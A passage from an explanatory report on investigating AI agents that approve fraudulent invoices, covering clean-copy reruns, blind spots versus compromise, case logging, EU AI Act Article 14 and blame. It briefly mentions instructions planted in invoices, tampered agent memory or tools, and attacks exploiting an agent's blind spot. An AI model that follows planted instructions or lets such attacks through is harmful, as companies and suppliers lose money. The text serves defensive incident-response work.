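2. Rerun a clean copy. The investigator checks the invoice for planted instructions, then gives it to a fresh copy of the agent several times. The copy should receive the search results saved in the first step. By now a fraud database may list the bank account, and a copy that searches again could flag an invoice that the original had no means of recognising. If the vendor has withdrawn the old model, the rerun can show only whether the current one has the same weakness.

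3. Obtain an independent review. Several people who know neither the verdict nor the outcome judge the invoice among their ordinary work. The clerk who approved it can't be one of them, but can explain what the screen showed, how many other invoices were waiting and what checks there was time for.

4. Decide between a blind spot and a compromise, using the four diagnostic questions. If the clean copy clears the invoice every time and the investigator finds neither planted text nor tampering, the agent has a blind spot. If the copy clears it only sometimes, the original miss may have been chance. If the copy always flags it, something differed on the day, and the investigator should look for altered memory or tools and for changes by the vendor. When too little evidence survives to decide, the company should repair both possible causes.

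5. Search past cleared items for the same type. The agent can't do this search, because it would clear the same items again. A plain database query for first payments to a new account of an existing supplier will find candidates, and people can check them. Searching only for the fraudster's name or address would miss attacks by anyone else who found the same weakness. The search should go back at least to the last change in the agent's model or instructions, and further if the earlier version also clears the invoice.

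6. Repair the agent, the arrangement or both. A rule that sends all changes of bank details to a person can start the same day, before anyone knows the full cause. The agent may then need access to the supplier's payment history. If most of the independent reviewers caught the fraud, the company should have people judge such invoices before they see the verdict. If few did, reviewers need better evidence, such as a telephone call to a number already on file.

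7. Retest the whole process. The test should use new invoices of the same type, because a repair may work only on the one that exposed the problem. It should also include genuine changes of bank details, to see how many the repaired process now blocks. The type then joins the regular seeded tests.

### What the logs leave out

Many companies could not complete the first step. Zeltser explains in *Awareness Training Won't Protect Employees from Their Own AI Tools* that when an employee carries out an AI tool's recommendation, most companies' logs record an ordinary human decision. The payment system shows that the clerk approved €40,000 at 10:42. The agent's advice, if anyone kept it, is stored in another system with no link to the payment. Investigators who see only the payment log will attribute the decision to the clerk.

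Training can't fix this. Zeltser calls it an engineering problem, and the solution is to give each item one case number that follows it through every system. Under that number, the company needs to keep:

- the item as it arrived
- the agent's model version, instructions, searches and results
- its verdict and explanation, and the time it gave them
- what the reviewer saw, and which pieces of evidence the reviewer opened
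- the reviewer's decision, its time and any reason given
- the action that followed

Banstola and colleagues kept much of this. Their assistant recorded its prompts, answers, tool use and evidence, which they could compare with the analysts' final reports. It also recorded which version of its instructions it was using. Analysts could write their own instructions and switch between versions, so two people using the same assistant at the same time might in effect have had different agents.

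The ICO recommends logging reviewers' decisions, including when they override the AI and why. A company that logs only overrides will have no record of a blind-spot attack, because the reviewer agreed with the agent. A filter arrangement has no reviewer to record, so the log entry should name the rule that closed the case and the manager who approved the rule.

Companies also have to decide how long to keep these records, which may contain private emails. If a company typically discovers fraud after four months, deleting the agent's searches after 30 days will make most investigations impossible.

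### Responsibility and Article 14

The EU's AI Act addresses automation bias, but only for high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, "in particular" when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. The wording has not changed since the EU adopted the act.

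The dates have changed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so Article 14 does not yet apply.

| System | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as employment, education and law enforcement | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
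| High-risk systems already in use before those dates | Only once their design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities and already in use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Of the examples in earlier sections, an agent that screens job applications is the most likely to count as high-risk. An agent that checks reported emails probably won't. The Commission's draft guidelines exclude AI used solely for cybersecurity from the critical infrastructure category, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The guidelines, dated May 2026, are not strictly binding, but in *AI Act Update*, Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) expect them to influence regulators. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement doesn't affect a system's classification under the same draft, so a company can't avoid the high-risk category by adding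 a human reviewer.

Even where Article 14 applies, it leaves a gap. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the act focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can use the manual to warn users about over-reliance, but the company that uses the agent decides how many items each person reviews, whether reviewers see the agent's verdict before they judge an item themselves, and whether anyone sees the items the agent cleared.

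Under UK data protection law, whether a decision counts as solely automated depends on what the human reviewer does. In its work on automated recruitment, the ICO describes a manager who rubber-stamps the rejection of candidates the software scored low. It treats those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. The example is about hiring, but a security team could apply the same test to its own approvals.

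Blaming the last person who approved the item after a successful attack doesn't fix the process that let the attack through. A company may be tempted to do it because that person's name is in the log and disciplining one clerk costs less than redesigning a process. But the agent will still clear the next invoice of the same type, and the clerk's replacement will see the same screen. Nearly half the analysts who saw the agent's verdicts in Bono's trial accepted a wrong clearance, so the replacement could easily make the same mistake. Staff who expect punishment are also less likely to report suspicions about something they approved last week, and those reports are among the few ways a company learns of a miss.

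It is fairer to judge the clerk by what the job made possible. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) takes four requirements for effective oversight from earlier research. The person needs enough knowledge of the system, the power to intervene, control over their own actions (which fatigue can weaken), and the intention to do the job properly. A clerk who approves 200 invoices a day from a screen that reads "Checked by agent" lacks the first and probably the third. The manager who set that workload and whoever decided what the screen would show are more responsible than the clerk.

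If the company's procedure required the clerk to phone the supplier about any new bank details and the clerk didn't, the company has good reason to raise that with the clerk. It should also check how often other clerks make the call. If most skip it because their queue leaves no time, disciplining one clerk won't get the calls made.
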